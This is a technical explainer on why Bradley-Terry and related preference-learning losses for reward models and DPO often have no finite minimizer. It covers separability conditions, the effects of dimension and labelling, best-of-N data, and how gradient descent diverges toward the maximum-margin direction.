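# Preference-learning losses with no finite minimizer: causes, consequences and remedies

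## Preference losses and what it means to have no minimizer

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons instead of scores. A person, or another model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model until its ordering agrees with those picks. Developers of language models rely on this method because qualities such as helpfulness are hard to write as a formula, and because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to give one a calibrated score. In the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which assigns every response a number. They then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers.

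Training a reward model means minimizing a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the comparisons. For the most common preference losses, there may be no finite set of parameters that minimizes the loss, because it may keep falling as the model increases the difference between the rewards of two responses. The learned reward then depends on when training stopped or what penalty was added, as well as on the comparisons.

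### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss

A comparison dataset is a list of triplets (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is a prompt, y⁺ the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other one. A reward model r assigns each response a number r(x, y). Only one combination of these numbers matters below, the reward gap

g = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The Bradley-Terry model links gaps to choices. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. It assumes that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

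σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. No finite gap gives exactly 1. The model is a strong simplification: Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

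To fit the reward, one maximizes the probability that the model assigns to the choices annotators actually made. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting loss in its standard form, as the average over the dataset of

−log σ(g) = log(1 + exp(−g)).

This loss is a form of logistic regression. Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a vector of features and θ the parameters. Then g = θ · (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)), and the formula above is the loss of an ordinary logistic regression whose inputs are differences of features, with every label equal to 1 and no intercept. In the classical setting, each item, such as a tennis player, has its own score, and the input vector has +1 in the winner's place, −1 in the loser's and 0 elsewhere. A modern reward model replaces the linear function with a neural network and applies the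 same logistic loss to the difference in rewards. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences". Statisticians have long known that the maximum-likelihood estimate in logistic regression does not always exist, and reward models have the same problem.

Many other methods keep the same structure but change the loss function. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) writes their common form as an average of ℓ(g), where ℓ is the loss function and the gap g is the difference between two scores. Whether a minimizer exists depends on how ℓ behaves for large gaps and on which combinations of gaps the model can produce.

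### One pair with one label

For the smallest possible dataset, a single labelled pair, the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)), where the gap g can take any real value. The loss is 0.693 at g = 0, 0.313 at g = 1, 0.0067 at g = 5 and about 0.000045 at g = 10. Its slope is −1/(1 + exp(g)), which is negative for every finite g, so increasing the gap always lowers the loss and no finite gap minimizes it. The loss approaches 0 as g grows but never reaches it.

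Now let several annotators label the same pair, and let p be the fraction who choose the first response. With g as the gap in that response's favour, the average loss becomes

p log(1 + exp(−g)) + (1 − p) log(1 + exp(g)).

The slope of the loss is σ(g) − p, so the minimum is where σ(g) = p, at g = log(p/(1 − p)). If three out of four annotators choose the first response, the best gap is log 3, about 1.10. For 99 out of 100 it is 4.60, and for 999 out of 1,000 it is 6.91. If all 1,000 choose the first response, no finite gap minimizes the loss. This happens whenever the labels are unanimous, however many there are, and a single dissenting label is enough to make the best gap finite.

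Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general version of this calculation in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They show that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over compared pairs, of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true preference probabilities to the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two are the same, so minimizing the loss means matching the model's probabilities to the true ones. A finite gap can match a true probability of 0.75, but matching a probability of 1 would require an infinite gap.

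Much of the theory assumes conditions that guarantee a finite minimizer. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for instance, assumes that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with some true reward and that the model class contains it, and concludes that the true reward minimizes the expected logistic loss. This is correct, because a finite true reward puts every preference probability strictly between 0 and 1, but it applies to an unlimited supply of labels. In a finite sample, the observed frequency for a pair can be 0 or 1 even when the true probability is not. When the true probability is 0.75, four independent annotators all agree about 32 percent of the time, and a single label always gives a frequency of 0 or 1. One label per pair is common. For example, the Anthropic dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used contain 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and one preference label.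 In real datasets the pairs share parameters, so labels on one pair limit the gap on another. Whether they limit it enough for a finite minimizer to exist depends on a property of the whole dataset, separability.

### Attained, approached, unbounded

Let L(θ) be a loss defined for all finite parameter vectors θ. The infimum of L is the greatest number that L never goes below, or minus infinity if there is no such number.

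- The loss attains its infimum at some finite θ, which is then a finite minimizer. With three labels against one, the average loss reaches its lowest value, 0.562, at g = log 3.
- The infimum is finite, but the loss only approaches it. With one label, log(1 + exp(−g)) tends to 0 as g grows.
- The loss falls without limit. The loss −g does this, since a larger gap always lowers it by the same amount.

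L has a finite minimizer if it is continuous and coercive, meaning that it rises to infinity whenever θ goes to infinity in any direction. The three-against-one loss is coercive in g because a large gap of either sign produces a large loss on at least one label. The one-label loss is not coercive because it keeps falling as g increases.

Rafailov and colleagues encountered the unbounded case in practice when, as a baseline, they trained a language model simply to raise the log-probability of the preferred response and lower that of the other. Up to a weighting coefficient, the loss is −log π(y⁺) + log π(y⁻), where π(y) is the probability the model gives to response y, and it tends to minus infinity as π(y⁻) tends to 0. When they applied it to summarizing Reddit posts, the model produced long strings of the word "when". They attributed this to "unconstrained likelihood minimization" and left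 the baseline out of their summarization and dialogue experiments. The slope of the logistic loss shrinks as the gap between the two log-probabilities grows, so a pair the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contributes little to the gradient. The slope never reaches zero, however, so widening the gap always lowers the logistic loss too.

The infimum of a loss need not be 0, and bounding the reward does not by itself produce a minimizer. Suppose a designer uses a hyperbolic tangent to squash each reward into the interval from −1 to 1 and gives each of the two responses its own parameter. The reward gap then stays below 2, so the loss stays above log(1 + exp(−2)), about 0.127. The predictions converge as the loss approaches this infimum, but the parameters still go to infinity because the hyperbolic tangent reaches its limits only there. Restricting the parameters to a closed and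 bounded set does guarantee a minimizer, since a continuous function on such a set always attains its minimum, though the minimizer may lie on the boundary the designer chose.

Papers on preference learning often write "arg min" for the fitted reward without checking that one exists. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) are more careful in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They derive an equation that the optimal policy for their modified loss must satisfy if an optimum exists, and then treat existence as a separate problem. Existence needs separate treatment because setting a gradient to zero describes a minimizer only if the loss has one.

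### Shifts are harmless, scale is not

Having no minimizer is different from having too many, though the two are easy to confuse. *RePO* (2025) replaces the logistic curve with one of the form max(0, −g), which is positive only when the model orders a pair wrongly. With one label, this loss has its minimum, 0, at every g ≥ 0. It therefore has infinitely many finite minimizers, and these include the reward that rates both responses the same, so a finite minimizer can exist and still be useless.

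The Bradley-Terry loss also does not determine the rewards uniquely. Adding 10 to the reward of every response leaves every gap unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. The same holds for a shift that varies from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Practitioners remove the ambiguity by convention, for example by requiring the rewards to average zero. Fang and colleagues warn that such a convention does not guarantee a finite solution, and the one-label example shows why. Requiring the two rewards to sum to zero makes them g/2 and −g/2 but does not limit the gap g, so the loss still keeps falling as g grows.

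Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant does change the model's predictions. Under a reward gap of 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators choose the better response 73 percent of the time. Doubling all rewards raises the prediction to 88 percent, and multiplying them by five raises it to 99.3 percent. The ordering of responses stays the same, as does the model's accuracy at guessing which response wins, but its calibration changes, meaning the agreement between the probabilities it predicts and the frequencies that occur. Disagreement among annotators determines how large the fitted scale should be. If the reward ranks the preferred response higher in every labeled comparison, enlarging the scale always lowers the loss, so no finite minimizer exists.

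### From rewards to policies

A reward of the wrong scale would matter little if developers used it only to rank responses. In RLHF they use it to train a policy, meaning a language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses, and there scale has large effects. For a fixed prompt, let π₀ be the reference policy, the model from which preference training starts. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

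(average of r(y) when y comes from π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence here is the average under π of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and the coefficient β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. The solution has a closed form:

q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses y.

The proof takes one substitution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals q and negative otherwise. So for any fixed reward with finite Z, which includes every bounded reward, exactly one policy maximizes this objective. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007, and says the language-model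 literature largely rediscovered it.

Dividing q(y₁) by q(y₂) cancels Z and leaves the relation that does most of the work:

policy odds = reference odds × exp(gap/β).

Adding the same constant to every reward also cancels, so it changes neither the policy nor the loss. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reward and the reference policy favour different responses. The first response has reward 1.0 and reference log-probability −5.95, and the second has reward 0.75 and reference log-probability −4.05. The reference policy therefore favours the second by a factor of about 6.7. The two effects balance when β equals the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The optimal policy prefers the second response when β is above that value and the first when β is below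 it.

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default in their experiments. The table applies that value to two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. Its last column gives the worse response's share of their combined probability.

| Reward gap | Annotators prefer the better response | Policy odds, exp(gap/0.1) | Policy's share for the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | about 22,000 to 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
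| 2 | 88.1% | about 490 million to 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

A nearly deterministic policy does not prove that the loss has no minimizer. In the first row, more than a quarter of annotators would choose the worse response, yet the optimal policy produces it about once for every 22,000 times it produces the better one. The gap is only 1, so nothing has diverged, and the minimizer may well exist. Smaller coefficients make the policy even more extreme. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 already gives odds above 10⁴³ to 1.

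Multiplying the reward by a constant c turns exp(gap/β) into exp(c × gap/β), which has the same effect as dividing β by c. A gap of 5 at β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues chose for summarization, gives the same odds as a gap of 1 at β = 0.1. The KL coefficient β therefore has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward. If the comparisons leave that scale without a finite best value, training the reward model for longer enlarges every gap in proportion, which is equivalent to lowering β. In the limit, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce, as Zhao notes for β tending to 0. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward with β times the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), so if the gap between two responses grows without bound, the policy's odds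 of producing one over the other do too.

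## Separable comparisons: when the best-fitting reward is infinite

A single unanimous pair has no finite best gap, but a reward model fits many pairs at once, and one pair can limit the gap for another. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the three gaps sum to zero, so widening one must narrow another, and the loss cannot keep falling. A dataset has a finite minimizer only if such conflicts block every direction in which the loss would otherwise keep falling. Most preference data for language models do not meet this condition.

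### Ford's condition

Suppose that every response has its own free reward, and draw an arrow from winner to loser for each comparison. The Bradley-Terry loss then has a unique finite minimizer, up to a shift of all rewards, exactly when the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. L. R. Ford Jr. proved this in 1957 for exponentiated rewards, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) carries the theorem over to the scale used here. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) also credits Zermelo's 1929 paper. The MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the minimizer of the Bradley-Terry loss. The condition fails if the responses can be split into two groups and one group won every comparison against the other, as *The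 existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) explains for sports teams.

Suppose that, among four responses to one prompt, A and B each beat the other once, C and D each beat the other once, and B beats C once. Adding 1 to the rewards of A and B leaves the gap within each pair unchanged but raises B's reward relative to C's, which lowers the loss on that comparison. Any finite rewards can be improved this way, so none minimize the total loss. The total can get arbitrarily close to 4 log 2, about 2.77, but never reaches it. This limit is the smallest possible loss on the four comparisons within the pairs. The same step works on any connected set of comparisons that is not strongly connected, because some group of responses has beaten at least one response outside the group and lost to none, so raising the whole group's rewards equally lowers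 the loss.

If we add one upset, in which D beats A, the wins form a loop from A to B to C to D and back to A. When all four rewards are equal, each of the six comparisons has a loss of log 2, for a total of 4.16. Any better set of rewards must keep the loss on every comparison below 4.16, so a winner's reward can be no more than log 63, about 4.14, below the loser's. A chain of at most three wins leads from any response to any other, so no two rewards can differ by more than 12.43. With the average reward fixed at zero, all such rewards lie in a closed and bounded set, and the loss attains its minimum there because it is continuous.

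At the minimizer, B and D, which each won two of their three comparisons, share one reward, and A and C, which each won one of three, share another that is lower by log 2, or 0.69. The fitted probability that B beats D, which tended to 1 before the upset, is now exactly one half. The upset, between two responses that nobody had compared before, made the whole estimate finite, but six comparisons are still far too few to make it reliable.

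When the condition fails, Butler and Whelan's method finds which win probabilities the data still determine. If chains of wins run both ways between two teams, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs only one way, the team at its winning end has a fitted probability of 1 of beating the other, even if the two never met, as with A and D before the upset. If no chain runs either way, the probability is arbitrary. A standard algorithm finds all the chains in time proportional to the cube of the number of teams. Butler and Whelan recommend running it before fitting, because an infinite estimate is usually the reason a fitting procedure reaches its iteration limit.

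In a dataset with many prompts, annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so the full graph is never connected and Ford's condition always fails. Part of that failure is harmless, because the rewards for one prompt can be shifted relative to those for another without changing the loss. Bong and Rinaldo count this case as non-existence too, because the estimate is not unique. A finite minimizer, unique or not, exists exactly when every arrow lies on some closed loop of wins.

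### Rewards computed from features

Reward models compute rewards from features instead of setting each response's reward independently, so a comparison on one prompt can limit the reward gap on another. For a linear reward with parameters θ, let zᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair i, so that the gap is θ · zᵢ. Assume that the vectors zᵢ span the parameter space, which rules out parameters that affect no gap. Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that every dataset then falls into one of three cases.

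- Complete separation: some θ makes every gap positive. Scaling that θ up drives the loss to 0, and no finite θ gets there. These are the separable data.
- Quasi-complete separation: no θ makes every gap positive, but some nonzero θ makes none negative. Moving along that θ lowers the loss on some pairs and leaves the others unchanged, so again no finite minimizer exists, though the infimum is above 0.
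- Overlap: every nonzero θ makes at least one gap negative. The loss has a finite minimizer in this case only.

Suppose a reward has two features, length and politeness. In one pair, the annotator preferred the politer of two equally long responses, and in another, the longer of two equally polite ones. Any positive weights on both features rank both pairs correctly, so separation is complete. Now suppose a third pair has the same difference in length as the second and equal politeness, but the annotator preferred the shorter response. The best weight on length is then 0, while the weight on politeness still grows without limit. This is called quasi-complete separation. A fourth pair, in which the annotator preferred the less polite response, produces overlap and makes both weights finite. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*,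 suspect that statisticians know quasi-complete separation less well than the other two cases. It is easy to miss because the training loss levels off above zero while some of the weights keep growing.

Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, give a short proof. If some nonzero θ makes no gap negative, the loss stays bounded along the ray tθ as t grows. When the zᵢ span the space, the loss is strictly convex, and a strictly convex function with a minimizer must rise to infinity along every ray. The loss therefore has no minimizer. Under overlap, at least one gap goes to minus infinity along every ray, so its loss goes to plus infinity. The total loss is then coercive and has a minimizer.

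Ford's graph condition is the special case in which each response has its own feature. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, warn that graph arguments do not automatically carry over to general features. Features can supply a finite minimizer where the graph condition fails. For example, if a polite response wins on one prompt and another loses on a different prompt, the two comparisons push the weight on politeness in opposite directions, even though they share no response. Linear features cannot remove a finite minimizer where the graph condition holds, because they only restrict which rewards the model can produce. A loop of wins that keeps unrestricted rewards from diverging therefore does the same for linear ones.

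A linear program can test a dataset for separation. The version Candès and Sur use maximizes the sum of the gaps while keeping every gap at or above zero and every parameter between −1 and 1. A positive maximum means separation, and a maximum of 0 means overlap. No such test is available for a neural network, but if a reward model ends in a linear layer, as most do, and can order every training pair correctly, its loss has no finite minimizer. Once every pair is ordered correctly, doubling the weights of that layer doubles every gap and lowers the loss.

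### Dimension and signal strength

Separation is almost automatic when there are at least as many features as pairs, because if the vectors zᵢ are linearly independent, some θ satisfies θ · zᵢ = 1 for all of them, whatever the annotators chose. Thomas Cover's work from the 1960s extends this to larger datasets. Suppose the labels are coin flips, unrelated to the features, and the number of features d and the number of pairs n grow together. Under Cover's assumptions on the features, the data are separable with probability tending to 1 when d/n is above one half, and overlap with probability tending to 1 when it is below. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 represents text with 4,096 numbers, so by Cover's rule a linear reward on those numbers could fit nearly 8,000 meaningless labels without error.

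Real labels depend on the features, and Candès and Sur show that this lowers the threshold. They assume Gaussian features and a logistic model that is correct. Let γ be the standard deviation of the true reward gap across pairs. For a model without an intercept, which is the form a preference loss takes, the critical value of d/n is

h(γ) = minimum over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²].

Here X and Z are standard normal variables, the label Y is 1 with probability σ(γX) and −1 otherwise, and V is the product XY. When γ = 0, V is an independent normal variable, the expectation equals (1 + t²)/2, and the minimum is one half, as in Cover's result. When γ is very large, Y nearly always has the sign of X, so V is nearly always positive, and taking t very negative makes the expectation close to 0. With strong enough preferences, even a dataset with many more pairs than features is therefore separable. Simulations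 with 4,000 observations matched the predicted boundary closely. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends the result to other models of binary outcomes and to a wider family of feature distributions, so the result is not specific to the logistic curve.

These results describe a limit, whereas Chardon and colleagues prove a rule for finite samples with standard Gaussian features. In their rule, n is the number of pairs, d is the number of features, and B is the length of the true parameter vector, or e if that is larger. If n is at least a constant times B(d + t), a finite minimizer exists with probability at least 1 − exp(−t). If n is below a smaller constant times B(d + t), that probability is at most 1 − exp(−t), provided d is at least 70 and t is at least 1. The number of pairs needed therefore grows in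 proportion to the strength of the preferences as well as the number of features. Stronger preferences make the size of the difference between responses harder to estimate, even though they make the better response easier to identify, and near separation the fitted probabilities become overconfident. Gaussian features are the favourable case, since for some other light-tailed distributions the required number of pairs grows exponentially in B.

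Bong and Rinaldo answer the same question for free rewards. Their bound uses the Fisher information, which weights each comparison by σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), where g is the true gap. The weight is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0066 for a gap of 5, so about 38 comparisons with a gap of 5 carry as much information as one even match. With d items and n comparisons, if the second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix is at least 2 log d / n, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d. That eigenvalue is small when some group of items has few informative comparisons with the rest, so Ford's condition can fail even in a large dataset.

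### One label against a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives the smallest example of such a case. It has three responses, called arms, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, and arms 1 and 3 once.

Arm 1 should win about 731 of the thousand comparisons, which gives a fitted gap of about 1.0 with a standard error of 0.07. In the remaining pair, arm 1 beats arm 3 with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, under the Bradley-Terry model. This pair is compared only once, so whichever arm wins has won every comparison between them, and the fitted gap is infinite.

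If arm 1 wins, the fitted reward puts arm 3 infinitely far below arm 2, although the two are equally good. A policy trained on this reward still favors arm 1. If arm 3 wins, that one label out of 1,001 puts it infinitely far above arm 1. Policy odds grow as exp(gap/β), so for any fixed β the policy produces only arm 3, provided the reference policy can produce it. The policy's true reward is then 0, when arm 1 would have given 1. With ten arms like arm 3, each compared once with arm 1, the chance that at least one beats arm 1 is 1 − 0.731¹⁰, or 96 percent.

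Their Theorem 2.2 generalizes the example. For every n above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted reward's expected loss on fresh comparisons exceeds the true reward's by more than any constant. In the construction, each of the n comparisons is independently between arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and between arms 1 and 2 otherwise. The chance that exactly one is between arms 1 and 3 is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 0.36. The chance that arm 3 then wins is above 0.26, so both happen with probability above 0.09. A corollary shows that, with the same probability, the policy that picks the arm with the highest fitted reward loses one unit of true reward.

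The figure of 0.09 understates the probability of infinite expected loss. The proof includes only samples in which arm 3 wins, but an infinite gap in arm 1's favour also gives infinite expected loss, because arm 3 would win 27 percent of new comparisons between the two. Including every sample in which arms 1 and 3 are compared at least once and the same arm always wins raises the probability to about 0.51 for large n.

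The theorem is consistent with the textbook result that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the truth. That result assumes the distribution of comparisons stays fixed as n grows, so every pair in it eventually receives many labels. Here the rare pair becomes rarer as n grows, so it receives one label on average at any n. Zhu and colleagues take this to be the cause of overfitting in reward models generally, and propose iterative data smoothing, which gradually replaces the hard labels with the model's own predictions. The example proves that thin coverage can cause the failure. Whether it is the main cause in large networks, which share parameters between pairs, is an empirical question.

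### Accidental unanimity

In the three-arm example no preference is certain, and the fitted gap is infinite only because the sample is small. If 80 percent of annotators would choose the first of two responses, the right gap is log 4, or 1.39. The probability that m independent labels all agree is 0.8ᵐ + 0.2ᵐ.

| Labels on the pair | All agree | All agree on the less popular response |
|---|---|---|
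| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 52% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 0.00001% |

If the true preference in every pair is 80 percent, a single label per pair makes the best-fitting reward gap infinite, and the gap favors the wrong response one time in five. Extra labels quickly correct the direction of the gaps but are slower to make them finite. With ten labels on each of 10,000 such pairs, about 1,070 pairs will still have unanimous labels. If the rewards for those pairs can vary freely, they have no finite best values.

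Labels in a small sample can be unanimous by chance or because the preference is deterministic, with a true probability of exactly 1, and the sample alone is not enough to tell which. If the separation is accidental, the true reward gap is finite, and more labels or a sensible penalty can bring the estimate closer to it. If the preference is deterministic, the expected loss itself has no finite minimizer, so collecting more labels will never produce one, and any finite gap is the designer's choice.

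### Why language-model data are usually separable

The Bradley-Terry model works well for ranking chatbots in public arenas. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model. With that many matches, even a weak model will have beaten a strong one at some point, and the graph of wins is strongly connected. In reward-model training, by contrast, annotators typically see each response once, in one pair, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N free rewards from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. With free rewards, separation in such a dataset would be complete, because every arrow would stand alone and none would lie on a loop.

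Collecting several responses per prompt helps less than one might expect. If one person ranks four responses, the ranking yields up to six pairs, but the higher-ranked response is preferred in every pair, so the preferences never form a loop. A loop forms only if two people disagree or one person gives contradictory answers.

This leaves the features to produce overlap, and as Sun and colleagues note, features also let a model score responses it has never seen. A small set of features would easily produce overlap, because annotators disagree about length, tone and caution. But a fine-tuned language model has far more parameters than there are pairs, and can usually distinguish one pair from another by some difference in wording. A pair that appears twice with opposite labels is the clearest obstacle to complete separation, but a dataset with one label per pair contains few of these. Even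 with such pairs, separation may be quasi-complete, with finite gaps for the disputed pairs and infinite gaps elsewhere.

Experiments are consistent with this, though they don't prove exact separability. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on two datasets of human preferences, with 57,900 and 137,000 pairs. They trained a separate copy on each of 25 random subsets, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. They then compared the probability that the models gave to the human choice when the pair was in the training data and when it was not. For most pairs, the models trained on that pair gave the human choice a high probability.

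The extra fit was mainly on pairs where users had expressed a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which the model can reduce by safely widening the gap on pairs it already orders correctly. For the smaller dataset, part of the effect was built into the training objective, which included the users' stated margins, but the pattern also appeared in the larger dataset, where the objective did not include them.

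Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, reports a similar experience in *Command A* (2025). Its reward models memorized their training data so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass. Cohere therefore trained them for a single pass on about 4 million lower-quality samples, then in a second stage on about 350,000 better ones. One would expect such a collapse from a model that can fit nearly every label, but it does not show how many labels these models had fitted.

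The problem also arises in theoretical work. Sun and colleagues cap the logarithm inside the KL divergence at a constant when they prove that a neural reward model converges to the true preference probabilities. Without the cap, the error would be infinite if the model assigned probability 0 to even one possible outcome.

Choosing the pairs carefully does not rule out separation either. Li and Xu point out that the answers to a questionnaire can be separable even when the questionnaire is informative about every parameter. The size of the estimate along the diverging direction then depends mainly on the strength of any penalty the analyst adds. Without a penalty, it depends on when training stopped. DPO fits a policy to the same kind of disjoint pairs, and its KL coefficient does not prevent the divergence.

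### Best-of-N pairs

So far separation has come from having too few labels, but best-of-N sampling, a common way of building preference data, produces it with any number of labels. A developer draws N responses to a prompt, and a judge, often a reward model, picks the best as the preferred response. The rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes this procedure for a judge that follows a fixed hidden reward without error.

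In every pair, the preferred response is the one with the higher hidden reward, because the other could not have been the best of a batch that contained both. The true probability that the better response is preferred is therefore 1 for every pair that can occur. As Pukdee and colleagues show, the Bradley-Terry loss then falls whenever a gap in the fitted reward grows in favour of the better response. If the model class is unbounded, no finite minimizer exists even with infinite data. The hidden rewards of two responses may differ by only 0.01, but the labels show only which response has the higher reward.

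The minimizer becomes finite if the developer draws the rejected response afresh from the base model instead of taking it from the same batch as the chosen one. A poor response can then be the best of a weak batch and be paired with a better rejected response, so both orders occur. Up to a constant for each prompt, the minimizer equals the logarithm of the ratio of how often a response is the best of a batch to how often the base model produces it.

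With three equally likely responses and N = 2, the worst response is the best of its batch with probability 1/9, the middle with probability 3/9 and the best with probability 5/9. The learned gap between best and worst is log 5, or 1.61. For N = 8, the same calculation gives log 6,305, or 8.75. The ranking is correct in both cases, but the size of the gap depends on the developer's choice of N, not on how much better the best response is.

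Pukdee and colleagues prove that when both responses come from one batch, as is usual, the fitted gaps approach those of the independent version as N grows. The proof assumes that the rewards in the model class are bounded, and the constant in the result depends on that bound.

Best-of-N data can still be useful for ranking. One experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with an existing reward model as the judge, and trained a linear reward on top of a frozen Llama model. When pairs were scarce, a larger N gave higher accuracy, and 2,048 pairs with N = 16 did as well as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

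## How gradient descent diverges and what early stopping does

When a loss has no finite minimizer, the learned reward depends on how fast and in which direction the parameters grow, and on when the developer stops training.

### One pair over time

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Take a single labelled pair, treat its gap g as the only parameter, and start from g = 0. The slope of the loss is −1/(1 + exp(g)), so the gap grows at the speed

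dg/dt = 1/(1 + exp(g)).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(g) and integrating gives

g + exp(g) = t + 1.

For large t the exponential dominates, so the gap g is close to log t and the loss is close to 1/t. The gap is about 6.9 at t = 1,000 and about 13.8 at t = 1,000,000, so a run a thousand times longer only doubles it. But when three labels favor one response and one label favors the other, the gap comes within 0.01 of its best value, log 3, by t = 25 and then stays there.

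The reward gap grows logarithmically with training time t, but the optimal policy's odds of choosing the preferred response over the other grow much faster. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, these odds are exp(gap/β), or roughly t^(1/β). At β = 0.1 that is t¹⁰, so doubling the training time multiplies the odds by about a thousand.

The same equation shows how the gap depends on the number of agreeing labels. If all m labels on the pair agree and the loss is summed over them, the gap satisfies g + exp(g) = mt + 1.

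| Training time t | Gap with one label | Gap with 1,000 unanimous labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 6.90 | 15.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 13.82 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 20.72 | 1.5 |

Early in training, a pair with a thousand unanimous labels has a far larger gap than a pair with one label. Both gaps keep growing, but the difference between them settles at log 1,000, or about 6.9, so their ratio tends to 1. A model trained for long enough therefore treats the two pairs almost alike.

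### The maximum-margin limit

For a linear reward and many pairs, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out both the speed and the direction of the divergence. If some θ orders every pair correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss with a small enough constant step gives

θ(t) = θ̂ log t + ρ(t).

Here θ̂ is the shortest parameter vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. The length of θ therefore grows like log t, while its direction tends to that of θ̂. This is the maximum-margin direction, the unit vector that makes the smallest gap in the dataset as large as possible. Neither the starting point nor the step size affects this limiting direction. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved in *Implicit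 Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that for non-degenerate data the result holds for any constant step size, even one so large that the loss oscillates on the way down.

This happens because the gradient weights a pair with a large gap by about exp(−gap), so a pair with a gap of 15 contributes about 150 times less than a pair with a gap of 10. As all the gaps grow, the pairs with the smallest gaps supply nearly the whole gradient, and they alone determine the final direction of θ. In preference data, these pairs are likely to include near-ties and labelling mistakes, which are hard for a model to order as the annotator did.

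Convergence to this direction is very slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the limiting direction shrinks only like 1/log t. For example, suppose the preferred response is one unit longer in one pair and two units politer in another, and the responses are otherwise equal. The smallest weight vector that gives both pairs a gap of 1 has a weight of 1 for length and 0.5 for politeness, so the ratio of the politeness weight to the length weight tends to 0.5. Under gradient flow, this ratio is 0.60 at t = 1,000 and 0.55 at t = 1,000,000.

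The direction of the parameter vector roughly matches its limit long before it fully converges. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) reports simulations in which the direction settled early while the length kept growing slowly, and proves a bound on the time needed for partial alignment. For features of length at most 1 and a margin of 0.1, the bound covers a cosine of only about 0.1 between the current direction and the limit, or about 0.3 for favourable datasets. The simulated runs aligned more closely than the bound guarantees.

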